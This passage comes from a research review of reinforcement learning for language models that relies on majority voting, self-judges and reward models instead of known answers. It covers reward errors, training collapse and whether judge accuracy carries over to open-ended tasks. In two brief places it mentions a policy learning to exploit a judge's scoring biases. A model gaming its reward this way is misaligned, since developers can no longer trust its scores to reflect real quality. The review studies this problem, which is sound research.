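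An experiment on a 1.7B model confirmed the difference. The researchers reversed about 20 per cent of the correct rewards and compared the expected update with the true one, where a value of 1 means that both point the same way. The value was 1.01, within error of 1, when they chose which rewards to reverse at random. It fell to 0.29 when they reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers. Majority voting scored 0.997, and a reward model trained on preferences scored 0.982.

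This suggests that the kind of mistake a judge makes can matter more than how many it makes. A judge that always gives higher scores to long or confident reports makes the same mistake on every question, and a larger batch won't remove it. The trained reward model fell only slightly short, but it was measured before the policy had learned to exploit its scoring biases.

The result doesn't contradict the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues studied runs of about 20 steps and found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than expected by chance. Even in those runs, voting mostly made the model more consistent. The share of problems on which the most common of 64 answers was correct rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voting, and to 84.5 per cent with the true answers.

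Training on very few problems can avoid collapse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the model stayed stable through 600 steps of training on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems. Training on 32 problems improved its scores on other competition problems even when almost all the majority answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. Majority voting is therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of tasks, but not for training it at length.

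Longer training seems to need some correct answers from outside the model, because methods that add no outside information only delay collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* recommends stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to help decide when. *Checking the Checkers* reports that true labels for 20 per cent of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a selection rule that tended to pick wrongly labelled problems also greatly reduced collapse.

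DRACO's self-judge remains unproven by this standard. Its rubrics give it more information than a vote does, but 100 training steps are too few to rule out a later collapse.

### Does good judgement carry over?

A developer might calibrate a judge on tasks with known outcomes and then use it on tasks without them. The best argument for this is that checking work is often easier than doing it, and that the same checking skills apply to many tasks. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, small models trained on their own verdicts about an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The verdicts' accuracy dipped around step 200, as training pushed the policy toward exploiting them, then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

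In the same experiment, an instruction-tuned 1.7B model judged reliably with either of two prompts, but the base version did so with only one of them. If rewording a prompt can spoil a model's judgement on simple arithmetic, switching from arithmetic to research reports could too.

*RLAnything* offers more direct evidence that judging isn't a single skill. Raising λ from 1 to 4, which gave the judge's own verdicts more weight in its training, increased its accuracy on single steps from 55.5 to 57.4 per cent but reduced its accuracy in predicting outcomes from 62.4 to 60.2 per cent. The differences are small, and a stronger model supplied the step labels. But if one kind of judgement can improve while the other worsens on the same household tasks, calibrating a judge on outcomes may not help it judge steps in a different task.

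Evidence that a policy's skills transfer between tasks is easier to find, but it doesn't show whether a judge's accuracy transfers too. In *DR Tulu*, training on long reports improved short answers, and in DRACO, training on personal apps improved banking service. None of these experiments calibrates a judge on checkable tasks, freezes it, and then compares its verdicts on open-ended work with those of people. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human ratings of their criteria, and that a consistent judge can still be consistently wrong.

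Some of what people value in open-ended work also has no counterpart in checkable tasks. A judge can learn from tasks with known answers to notice a false claim or a missing citation in a report on a rare disease, but it can't learn from them how much detail a frightened patient wants or which of two accurate reports a doctor would find more useful.
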